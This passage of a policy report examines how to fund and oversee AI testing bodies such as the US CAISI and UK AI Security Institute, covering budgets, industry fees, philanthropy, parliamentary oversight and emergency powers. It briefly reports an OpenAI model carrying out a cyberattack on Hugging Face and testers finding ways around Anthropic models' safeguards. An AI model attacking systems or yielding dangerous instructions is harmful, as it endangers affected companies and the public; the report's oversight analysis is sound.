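The table applies these figures to the sums that members of Congress have discussed. It is based on assumed costs of about $472,000 per post, including overheads, and $2.75 million to $3.4 million per published report, the averages in NIST's existing and requested budgets.

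| Yearly sum | Origin | Posts | Published test reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Maximum for fiscal 2026 | about 21 | 3–4 |
| $20 million | House authorization bill | about 42 | 6–7 |
| $27 million | President's request for 2027 | about 57 | 8 (NIST's forecast) |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | about 212 | 30–36 |

The last row is the least reliable because CAISI may not be able to find 200 suitable people at government salaries. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House science committee in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. The authorization bill would let the commerce secretary ignore the normal pay rules for up to 15 experts. Roll Call reports that Obernolte proposed removing that limit, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew the right number.

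The number of reports is also a poor measure of what the public gets. One thorough test that finds a serious flaw may be worth more than ten routine ones. If Congress judges an agency by the number of reports, the agency has a reason to publish many short ones. CAISI may do valuable work that it cannot publish.

At the July hearing Obernolte estimated that CAISI would eventually need close to $100 million a year. He cited OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is evidence that testing matters, but to choose between $27 million and $100 million, committee members need a list of the tests each sum would pay for. The bill would allow but not require the commerce secretary to study how much money the centre needs. Congress could require that study and set a deadline for it before approving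 the larger sum.

### Where the 2027 bills stand

The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The bill's paragraphs on NIST do not include a specific amount for CAISI. Since the laboratories would receive about $4 million less than the president requested, NIST could give CAISI the full $27 million only by making slightly deeper cuts elsewhere.

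The Senate acted later, and its Appropriations Committee's bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), was still a committee draft on 12 November. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, gives a total of $81.1 billion for all the agencies it covers. The Stand Up for Science Foundation found that the Senate's bills would keep most civilian research budgets close to their 2026 levels, and reported on 19 November that the two chambers had not agreed on the amounts.

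The House passed another stopgap on 9 December, two days before the existing one was due to expire on 11 December, according to Scripps News' *House passes short-term government funding bill to avoid looming shutdown* (2026). CBS News' *House and Senate push ahead with different plans to avoid government shutdown* reports that the Senate was pursuing a different plan. The House text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), sets the new expiry date as 19 March 2027, almost halfway through the fiscal year. It includes exceptions for Navy submarines and rural housing vouchers, and CAISI would need a similar exception to expand before then.

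### Promises for several years

The $20 million a year in Obernolte's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would run from 2027 to 2032. The bill would make the centre harder for a president to close, but the centre's legal basis would end five years after enactment, so Congress would have to decide whether to renew it. The centre would have to report each year on its budget, goals and measures of success to the House science committee and the Senate commerce committee, but the appropriations committees would still decide how much money it received.

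Agencies can get far less than Congress authorizes. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $17.8 billion for fiscal 2026 for the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, but Congress provided $8.75 billion. If CAISI received the same proportion of its authorized sum, it would get just under $10 million, roughly what it has now.

Congress can commit large sums for many years. In 2003 it set aside about $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, which bought drugs and vaccines against biological and other weapons. The government was likely to be the only large customer for a new anthrax vaccine, and companies were reluctant to develop one if Congress might cancel the purchase in the next budget.

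In 2004 the government awarded its first large BioShield contract, worth $877.5 million, to a small company, VaxGen, for an anthrax vaccine. It cancelled the contract two years later after VaxGen missed its deadlines. Most of the payment depended on delivery, which protected taxpayers even though Congress had given up its yearly decision on the fund. Similar protection would be harder to arrange for AI testing, because a committee can check that CAISI has delivered a report but can't easily tell whether the report made anyone safer.

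Later Congresses moved some of BioShield's money to other programmes. A legislature can always undo its predecessor's promise, but it has to do so openly, whereas a programme funded by yearly appropriations can shrink because nobody defends it.

### A fixed share of a science programme

The Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA between 1990 and 2003, protected research on risks in a different way. James Watson, who led the American project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced in 1988 that part of its budget would pay to study the project's ethical, legal and social implications. The NIH began with 3% and later raised the share to 5%. The Department of Energy, its partner in the project, set aside 3%.

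Congress wrote the NIH's 5% minimum into law in 1993. The director can spend less in a year with too few good proposals, but has to certify the shortage to committees in both chambers. CAISI's $10 million maximum only limits how much NIST can spend and doesn't require it to justify spending less.

The money created a field of research that hardly existed before. Researchers studied how insurers and employers might misuse genetic information, and in 1995 the programme's advisers helped draft recommendations on health insurance. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 restricts how health insurers and employers can use this information. The programme probably helped bring about the law, but patient groups and members of Congress also campaigned for it for over a decade, so it is hard to tell how much the research contributed. In 1997, a task force that the programme set up also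 recommended closer federal oversight of genetic tests, and the health department created an advisory committee on the subject the following year.

Critics in Congress thought the programme had no way to turn its studies into policy. In 1992 the House Committee on Government Operations called for a separate body to review policy on genetic information. Others objected that scientists controlled the money for scrutinising their own work. A researcher who depended on the genome institute for funding could easily study how to use genetic tests fairly, but had less reason to ask whether the government should slow the project down. In a 2014 review, Jean McEwen and colleagues at the institute credited the programme with a significant effect on research and public policy, but acknowledged that protecting its grantees' independence was a continuing challenge.

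The amount a fixed share provides also depends on which budget it comes from. Five percent of NIST's $56 million for AI would be $2.8 million, much less than CAISI already gets. Five percent of NIST's whole laboratory budget would be about $42 million. Neither amount is based on how dangerous AI is. A fixed share suited the genome project fairly well because the government paid for much of the science, so spending on ethics grew with the work that raised the ethical questions. Private companies pay for most advanced AI development, so a share of public research spending would not keep pace with it.

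### Charging the industry

Fees can make the industry that creates a risk pay for the government to check it, so the programme no longer has to compete with prisons and weather satellites for funding. The danger is that the agency starts to treat the companies as customers. American drug and nuclear regulators both charge fees, but they differ in how much say they give companies over the terms.

#### Drug review

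In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often took more than two years to review a new drug. Patients, especially people with AIDS, demanded faster decisions, and companies wanted to start selling sooner. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the FDA to hire more reviewers. In fiscal 2026 the fee for a full application with clinical data was about $4.7 million, and companies also paid a yearly fee for each approved product. Fees now cover around two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs.

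Congress has to renew the arrangement every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over what it will do with the money, including how quickly it will review applications. The FDA also has to consult patients and consumer groups, but they do not take part in the negotiations with industry. Congress then votes on the package shortly before the old fees expire, when rejecting it would mean dismissing many of the reviewers. The current law expires in September 2027.

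Congress kept two safeguards. The FDA can collect the fees only as the yearly spending laws allow, and only if Congress keeps its own funding above a set level. Without the second condition, legislators could replace public money with the fees and leave the agency more dependent on the companies each year.

The extra reviewers and deadlines made the FDA faster. Congress's auditors found in 2002 that the median time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

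The effect on safety is less clear. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times. Drugs approved just before a deadline had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but a later study by Carpenter and colleagues also linked these approvals to more safety problems.

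Faster approval saves lives too, if the drugs work. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access to drugs under the law had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 years, even if all of it was attributed to the law.

These studies measure the effects of deadlines and faster review. An agency funded entirely by taxes could have rushed to meet the same deadlines, but companies helped negotiate these deadlines in return for their fees. The evidence is therefore more reason to be wary of letting payers bargain over an agency's goals than of fees in general.

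#### Nuclear safety

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the companies that pay it less opportunity to bargain. Companies pay a yearly fee of roughly $5 million for each operating reactor and around $300 an hour for particular reviews and inspections. A 2018 law requires the commission to recover nearly all of its costs outside certain excluded activities, so in practice fees cover about 85% of its budget. Congress first decides how much the commission can spend, and the fees then repay the Treasury, so charging a company more does not give the commission a larger budget.

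The industry can still put pressure on Congress. The 2018 law limits the yearly fee for reactors, and a 2024 law lowered the hourly rate for companies seeking approval for advanced designs. A company that pays large fees has good reason to question the regulator's efficiency, which can also help taxpayers, but it has the same reason to oppose inspections that would improve safety.

In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. The NRC had let the plant run past the date by which its staff wanted it inspected. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to reduce the financial effect on the owner had strongly influenced that decision. The case shows a regulator protecting a company's finances, but it does not establish that fees were the reason, because tax-funded regulators also get to know the companies they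 inspect and may hope to work for them.

#### A fee for AI testing

A fee for each test would be a poor way to fund CAISI. Under Obernolte's bill, companies would submit their systems voluntarily and the centre would have no power to make or enforce rules. A company could avoid the fee by refusing the test, and CAISI would have a reason to please the companies that paid it the most.

A compulsory charge on large AI developers would avoid this if Congress set the rate in law, the Treasury collected the money and the appropriations committees decided CAISI's budget separately, as they do for the NRC. Legislators would need to exempt small companies, since a flat charge of several million dollars would hardly affect the largest developers but could ruin a new competitor. Separating CAISI's budget from the charge would keep companies from controlling it, but Congress could still cut it in a bad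 budget year.

### Private donors

Donors paid for research on AI risk long before governments did. The largest has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By Stephen McAleese's tally, it spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, more than four times CAISI's maximum for 2026. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, made an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from the risks of AI. If 1% of that went to AI risks in a single year, it would be $250 million.

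Philanthropic funding can disappear quickly. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had committed about $160 million to causes including AI safety by September 2022. FTX went bankrupt two months later and the fund's staff resigned, leaving some researchers without grants they had expected. Donors can also change priorities. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear risk, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. Neither organisation had to defend its decision to anyone who depended on the work.

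#### The case against foundation power

In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich argues that democracies should scrutinize large foundations as a form of private power, not simply thank their donors. A foundation has no customers who can stop buying from it and no voters who can remove it from office. Its founder can direct money to public purposes for decades, even after death, and American law requires little disclosure of how the foundation chooses those purposes.

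Taxpayers share the cost of tax-deductible gifts. An American donor who can deduct a $100 million gift from income taxed at 35% saves up to $35 million in tax. The government then has to raise that sum elsewhere or spend less. Elected representatives approved the general tax rule, but they have no say in whether the money goes to AI safety, an opera house or something else.

For AI risk, the donors' other interests make this worse. The OpenAI Foundation controls a company whose products CAISI tests. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a small non-profit laboratory. A donor with such ties may want to reduce the danger and still prefer research that leaves the company free to continue its work.

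#### The case for it

Reich would keep foundations because he thinks they can serve democracy in two ways. Many donors with different aims can support causes that a majority would neglect, so the government does not decide alone what counts as a public good. Foundations can also run long, risky experiments because they don't face elections or quarterly earnings reports. When an experiment succeeds, voters and their representatives can decide whether to pay for it on a larger scale.

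In 1991, for example, the Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, paid for research at Harvard on the danger that the collapsing Soviet Union would lose control of its nuclear weapons. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar used this research when they persuaded Congress to fund the removal and destruction of those weapons. The foundation risked its money first, and elected representatives judged the evidence before committing much larger sums.

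Funding for work on AI risk has followed a similar path, from private grants in the 2010s to the testing bodies that the British and American governments created in 2023. Open Philanthropy defended this kind of giving by saying that it looked for important problems that others neglected. Donors add something when they pay for work no government will fund, but mostly waste money if they duplicate a public programme.

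This is a good argument for starting a field of research. It weakens as governments take over the work, and it cannot show that the government was wrong to spend so little in the first place. A legislature may have neglected a danger through ignorance, or may have looked at the evidence and chosen to spend the money on hospitals. Donors also try to change public priorities. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations asked House appropriators to increase NIST's and CAISI's funding. The signatories included the research groups FAR.AI and the Institute for Progress, which have received Open Philanthropy grants, and the software company Workday. Anyone may send such a letter, and legislators can see who signed it and discount the advice if they wish.

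#### Donors' money inside Congress

Legislators find it harder to discount advice from their own staff. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was financing fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. It had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group, which the Horizon Institute for Public Service recruited and placed. Critics made the familiar complaint about neglecting present harms, and also feared that the fellows would favour licensing rules that protected leading AI companies from competition.

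Horizon replied that its funders do not choose the fellows or where they work. Congressional offices select and supervise the fellows, and can ignore their advice. Congress had few staff who understood AI, so without a fellow many offices would realistically have had no specialist at all. The programme also followed the practice of scientific societies, which have placed fellows in Congress since the 1970s.

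The same objection applies to industry money. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for another group of AI fellows in the Senate, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. A company that makes AI systems has a more obvious financial interest in AI laws than a foundation concerned about extinction. But a foundation can also influence which problems legislators hear about, even if it never instructs the fellows.

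Neither report proved that a fellow had changed a bill to please a funder, and such influence would be hard to detect because a fellow may have held the funder's views before applying. The stronger objection follows from Reich's own defence of foundations, which depends on elected representatives judging the donors' experiments independently. They cannot do this as well if the donors also pay the people who advise them.

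Congress could require offices to publish who pays each fellow and to keep fellows from working on bills that directly affect their funders. It could also pay the specialists itself. Thirty posts at $150,000 each would cost $4.5 million a year, less than half of what Congress allowed CAISI for 2026.

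## Placing the responsible body and keeping it answerable

Once a government has secured the money, it has to decide who will do the work. It can set up a unit inside a ministry, as Britain and the United States did for AI testing. The legislature can instead create a statutory body, whose purpose and powers it writes into law, or an independent regulator, which can also give orders to companies. The table shows who usually controls each type of body in Britain.

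| | Unit inside a ministry | Statutory body | Independent regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change its purpose | The minister, by announcement | Parliament, by changing the law | Parliament, by changing the law |
| Who can cut its money | The minister, within the department's budget | The minister who pays its grant | The minister, though fees may cover much of the cost |
| Who sees unpublished findings | The minister and officials | Its board, and anyone the law names | Its board, and the courts if a company appeals |
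| Who can question its head | Committees, but the head speaks for the minister | Committees, and the head speaks for the body | Committees, and the head speaks for the regulator |
| Power over companies | None of its own | Only what the law grants, such as access to information | Can refuse a licence or order a change |

MPs can question the head of a ministerial unit, but under government guidance known as the Osmotherly rules, civil servants give evidence on behalf of ministers and under their direction. If MPs ask whether the government is doing enough, they will probably hear the minister's view. The Climate Change Committee, which Parliament created by statute in 2008, can speak more freely. Its yearly reports to Parliament often criticise the government, which has to reply to them.

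In 1990 Parliament created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority to regulate a controversial technology. Elected members set a legal limit, which forbids scientists to keep a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and left the authority to decide which research projects get a licence. In 2010 ministers proposed to abolish the authority and give its work to other regulators, but they dropped the plan in 2013 after a public consultation. Closing a unit in their own department would have been much easier.

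A public body set up by law can still lack money, openness or independence. The US Congress created the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, in 1990 but did not fund its operations until 1998. The UK Parliament set up the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, by statute but left it outside the Freedom of Information Act. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without giving a cause, although the commission's founding law lists the grounds for removal.

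### A start-up inside a ministry

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced an initial £100 million for an AI taskforce, which became AISI that November. By mid-2026 AISI had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to the AI Security Institute's website. Its annual funding was more than six times CAISI's budget limit for 2026, even before converting pounds to dollars.

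In October 2026 the Treasury promised AISI another £120 million but did not state the period (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The money would raise AISI's yearly budget to about £106 million if spread over three years, or to £90 million if spread over five.

AISI's founders designed it "like a startup in the government" so that it could hire specialists and act quickly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge the design a success. AISI has attracted technical talent despite paying less than private companies, and has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing advanced models before release. A minister can set up such a unit in months, whereas the technology might change before Parliament passes a bill.

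Many of AISI's leaders have worked for the companies it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and an adviser to the prime minister on AI, used to lead a team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. This is hard to avoid in such a small field, but it creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) recommended stronger governance and transparency at the institute to guard against this.

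Conflicts of interest can also arise when someone takes a job in industry. In September 2026 the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, wrote to the government about Matt Clifford, who was taking a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA. Onwurah asked how officials had assessed the conflict, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal.

The government has also accepted help from companies that AISI tests. The Treasury's October package included a new laboratory for AI and biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory is separate from AISI, so the gift need not affect any test, but it gives ministers a reason to stay on good terms with both companies.

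### A new name and a new ministry

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to Onwurah about the change ten days later. The institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle said other programmes covered. He had also set up a team on criminal misuse. He kept loss of control as a concern, and warned in the letter that risks could come from the models themselves.

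Kyle decided which dangers the institute would study and told the committee afterwards. He was open about his reasons, and a narrower purpose may suit a small team. But if Parliament had written the institute's purpose into law, he would have needed members' approval to change it.

In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government abolished the technology ministry. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that responsibility for AI policy and for dealing with AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the Lords, worried that the reorganisation would slow AISI down for a year, and said "12 months is an eternity in AI". According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, a minister replied that the AI minister would now attend cabinet.

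The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister but made parliamentary oversight less clear. The Commons committee that has questioned AISI most closely this autumn exists to examine the business department, and AISI is no longer in the same department as most of the government's science work. For now, the committee can question Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, about AISI because he holds posts in both the business department and the Cabinet Office, but the next reorganisation could end that arrangement.

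Ministers could also give AISI a larger role. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help British companies become trusted providers of AI testing, an industry the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They accept that this would need a deliberate political decision. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress split the two jobs because critics thought promotion was weakening regulation. An institute that helps sell British testing services could likewise become reluctant to say that a popular test doesn't work.

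### Testing without the power to stop a release

AISI can test a model only if the developer agrees. In 2024 MPs on the science committee found that AISI had been unable to test some models before release, despite promises companies made at the AI summit of November 2023. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee wanted the government to name the developers that had refused.

In July 2025 a written question asked whether the technology secretary planned to give AISI statutory powers. In *AI Security Institute*, junior minister Clark (2025) replied that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and did not confirm or rule out new powers for the institute. Under that approach, a medical regulator would check an AI system that diagnoses patients. But a general-purpose model may have thousands of uses, and no sector's regulator is responsible for deciding whether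 a company should release it.

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies that make the most powerful AI models. According to the Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), the government had not introduced such legislation by October 2026. It had gained a power to make rules about illegal AI-generated content but had not used it.

On 16 June 2026, the Lords discussed Anthropic's launch of two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which AISI had tested beforehand. One peer said that AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards, including some that could expose instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model "regardless". The peer asked for a legal power to delay or prevent such a launch. According to the UK Parliament transcript, the minister said that the government had advised companies and regulators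 on how to protect themselves, and again defended regulation by sector.

The exchange did not establish how serious the flaws were at launch, and a tester with enough time and effort can find a way around almost any safeguard. Anthropic may have had good reasons to judge the remaining danger acceptable. Even so, a public institute had found the flaws at taxpayers' expense, and the company alone decided whether British users should face the risk.

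Three months later AISI temporarily lost its early access. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. Officials wanted to secure US systems first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The administration reversed the request after 17 days, which The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) attributes to a report in the Telegraph.

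A British law could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain. It would have helped in 2024, when companies chose not to cooperate, but it would have helped less in September 2026. If the American government forbade a company to share a model, the company would have to break American law or delay its British launch.

There is also a case for keeping testing voluntary. Companies have given AISI privileged access to their development methods, and might share only the legal minimum with a body that could punish them. American aviation deals with this problem by separating investigation from enforcement. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and can demand evidence, but only the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Britain could similarly let AISI demand a model for testing and give a regulator the power to delay the model's release.

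### Getting the institute before a committee

In July 2026, the Commons business committee asked to meet AISI as part of an inquiry into AI and work. On 7 September, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that AISI had not confirmed a meeting after almost two months. AISI had finally offered a date when MPs would be away at their party conferences. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," Byrne (2026) wrote, and he asked for an answer by 15 September.

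AISI gave evidence on 13 October, three months after the first request. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee heard first from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then from AISI and senior officials. Byrne said afterwards that officials had admitted the government still did not know how or when it would act. In a letter from the Cabinet Office on 23 September, Narayan (2026) had told him that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

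The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a long-term inquiry and published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The report lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to access models or halt their deployment. It concludes that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Governments usually reply to such reports within two months. Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reports that another committee had already called for a new body to oversee the whole AI supply chain.

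On 30 November Burnham read a committee of MPs parts of a letter he had received from AISI. The institute believed, though it was highly uncertain, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham proposed four principles, including independent checks on developers, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He did not announce a bill. The prime minister's office published the letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the same day.

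Parliament's pressure had some effect, since MPs questioned AISI and set out the gaps in the law. But they had to wait for a date that AISI would accept. They saw its warning because the prime minister chose to publish the letter, which a less cooperative one could have kept private.

### The American arrangement

Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the framework provided the basis for workable regulation but should have been mandatory. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* raises doubts about how well a voluntary system will work.

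The government soon used other powers to control releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies can supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. One peer told the Lords that the company had less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen. Another understood that officials had acted because of security flaws. Americans lost access too, and the models did not return until 1 July.

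The administration also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. In July a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, described officials deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approved releases.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026, Lawfare) calls the result a de facto licensing system. A company that knows officials can withdraw its product in an afternoon has a strong reason to volunteer for testing. But in October the administration still had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing those models with other governments. In November, The Information reported that officials would not provide the details (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

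An ordinary licensing law states which products need a licence, why officials can refuse one and how a company can appeal. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the June order instead relies on broad executive discretion and is meant to avoid ordinary rulemaking and the courts. Export controls make this easier because in 2018 Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the public consultation and judicial review that usually apply to agency rules.

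The American government had the power to act quickly, and if the flaws were as serious as officials believed, 90 minutes' notice may have been justified. Britain's institute had tested the same models but had no power to delay them. Congress could preserve the ability to act quickly while requiring the administration to publish its criteria. It could do this in the next spending law, even if it never passed a separate act on AI.

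### How legislatures oversee secret work

A test report might explain how to get a model to describe making a nerve agent, so officials have good reason to keep parts of it secret. Legislatures already oversee intelligence agencies, whose work is much more secret than AI testing.

In the United States, each chamber of Congress has an intelligence committee, and the law requires agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed". Members and staff with security clearance read documents in secure rooms and question officials in closed hearings. The committees also help set the agencies' budgets through classified instructions that accompany a public bill. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president can temporarily limit notice to eight congressional leaders.

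The prime minister nominates the nine members of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee from both Houses of Parliament, and Parliament appoints them. The committee can request secret information, but ministers can withhold some of it. It sends its reports to the prime minister, who can require it to remove passages that would harm the intelligence agencies' work. In October 2019 it sent Boris Johnson a report on Russian interference. The public did not see the report until July 2020, after a general election.

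Inspectors general are watchdogs inside American departments who report to Congress as well as to the department's head. They can examine secret files and interview staff, but cannot order a department to change a policy. The inspector general of the Commerce Department already covers NIST and therefore CAISI. A president can weaken this check by dismissing inspectors general, as Trump did in January 2025, when he removed about 17 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

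Auditors can examine secret spending too. Britain's National Audit Office audits the intelligence agencies' accounts. The US Government Accountability Office has security-cleared staff who study secret military programmes, but intelligence agencies have long disputed how much the office may see.

#### When closed oversight failed

The CIA began its brutal interrogation of terrorism suspects in 2002 but did not brief the full Senate intelligence committee until September 2006, the day President George W. Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. When the committee's staff later investigated, CIA officers searched computers that the agency had set aside for the staff's work. The CIA's own inspector general found in 2014 that this was improper.

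Legislators who do receive secret information may be unable to use it. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no. Wyden knew from classified briefings that the answer was false, but secrecy rules kept him from saying so. Voters learned about the collection of telephone records three months later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents to journalists.

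The programme also relied on a secret court's interpretation of a public law, so Americans could read the law without knowing what the government thought it allowed. The secrecy around the American AI framework is similar in this respect. Officials could publish the rules for access and withdrawal without revealing how to misuse any model.

### Whether this would suit AI testing

Closed oversight would help with the most dangerous findings, since a committee could read the full test results, ask whether the company had fixed the flaw and find out why officials had allowed the release. Britain may not need a new law for this, because the prime minister and the Intelligence and Security Committee can agree in writing to extend the committee's remit to other government security work.

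But AI testers also study products that millions of people use, and users deciding whether to trust a product need to know about its faults. Testers already share many of their results with companies so that developers can fix the faults. If a closed committee were the only outside body to see those results, the public would know less than the company with the most to lose from bad news.

Companies keep some of the relevant evidence secret. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit evaluator, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Byrne raised the redactions with Burnham on 30 November. Anthropic may have been right, but the public could not check. A committee with a legal right to the full version could have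 judged whether the redactions were reasonable without giving the information to competitors.

Intelligence committees may lack the technical knowledge to oversee testing well, so they would need advisers with both security clearance and experience of AI. The committees might also adopt the intelligence agencies' view that secrecy is the safest default. It would therefore be better for a science or business committee to oversee testing in public, and for the intelligence committee to review only material that is too dangerous to publish.

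A time limit would prevent many findings from staying secret longer than necessary. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give its maker 90 days to fix it before they publish. An AI institute could do the same when it finds a way around a model's safeguards. It would need to keep some knowledge secret for longer, such as instructions for building a weapon, because no update can make that knowledge safe. But it could still publish how the model performed and leave out the instructions.

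### Emergency powers

Cremer and Kemp warn that fear of a catastrophe can lead governments to take sweeping emergency powers, which they may keep or misuse. The two are particularly worried about mass surveillance. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considers what would follow if a future technology made it easy for one person to destroy a city or worse. One response he discusses is to monitor everybody closely enough to stop any attempt. Bostrom recognises that a government could abuse such a system, but Cremer and Kemp object that arguments about extinction can too readily make it seem reasonable.

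The Patriot Act of 2001 lends some support to their concern about permanence. Congress set several of the act's surveillance powers to expire in 2005, including the one the government later used to collect Americans' telephone records. Congress then repeatedly renewed that power, which did not lapse until 2020. Presidents have also renewed a national emergency over Iran every year since 1979.

There is also evidence that strong emergency powers may not save lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers*, compared countries' constitutions with their death tolls from natural disasters. After controlling for a disaster's severity, they found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to increase their power.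 Countries with such constitutions may differ in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that the powers caused the deaths, but it gives reason to doubt that a stronger executive would keep people safer.

The reply is that some dangers leave no time for debate. If thieves had copied a dangerous model and were about to publish it, a minister might have hours to act, and the thieves could learn from an open debate what officials knew. The June withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows that governments already believe they face such decisions. If a legislature provides no legal way to act quickly, ministers may stretch a law meant for something else, as critics think the American government did with export controls.

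Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations at once in a serious emergency, but they have to put them before Parliament as soon as possible. The regulations lapse seven days after that unless both Houses approve them, and 30 days after they are made in any case, though ministers can make new ones. A similar rule for AI would let a minister suspend a model within the hour but require legislators to vote within days on whether to continue the suspension. If the evidence was secret, the intelligence committee could examine it first and advise the other members.

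This would put members' votes on record and force ministers to defend a measure while it was still easy to reverse, though a frightened legislature could approve a bad measure anyway. The rule suits a pause in a model's release better than mass surveillance, because officials can restore access to a model but not lost privacy.

### Clauses for a founding law

A legislature that creates an AI testing body should write clauses into its founding law that:

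- define its purpose and the risks it covers, require a vote to change either, and leave the promotion of the AI industry to another body;
- let it test the most capable models before release as a condition of selling them in the country, with penalties for refusal;
- give the power to delay a release to a separate regulator, on published grounds and with a right of appeal to a court;
- allow an emergency suspension to take effect at once but end within seven days unless the legislature approves it;
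- give its head a fixed term, and require the government to publish its reasons for any early dismissal;
- name the committee that oversees it, and require its head to appear within 20 sitting days of a request and to speak for the body, whichever ministry it reports to;
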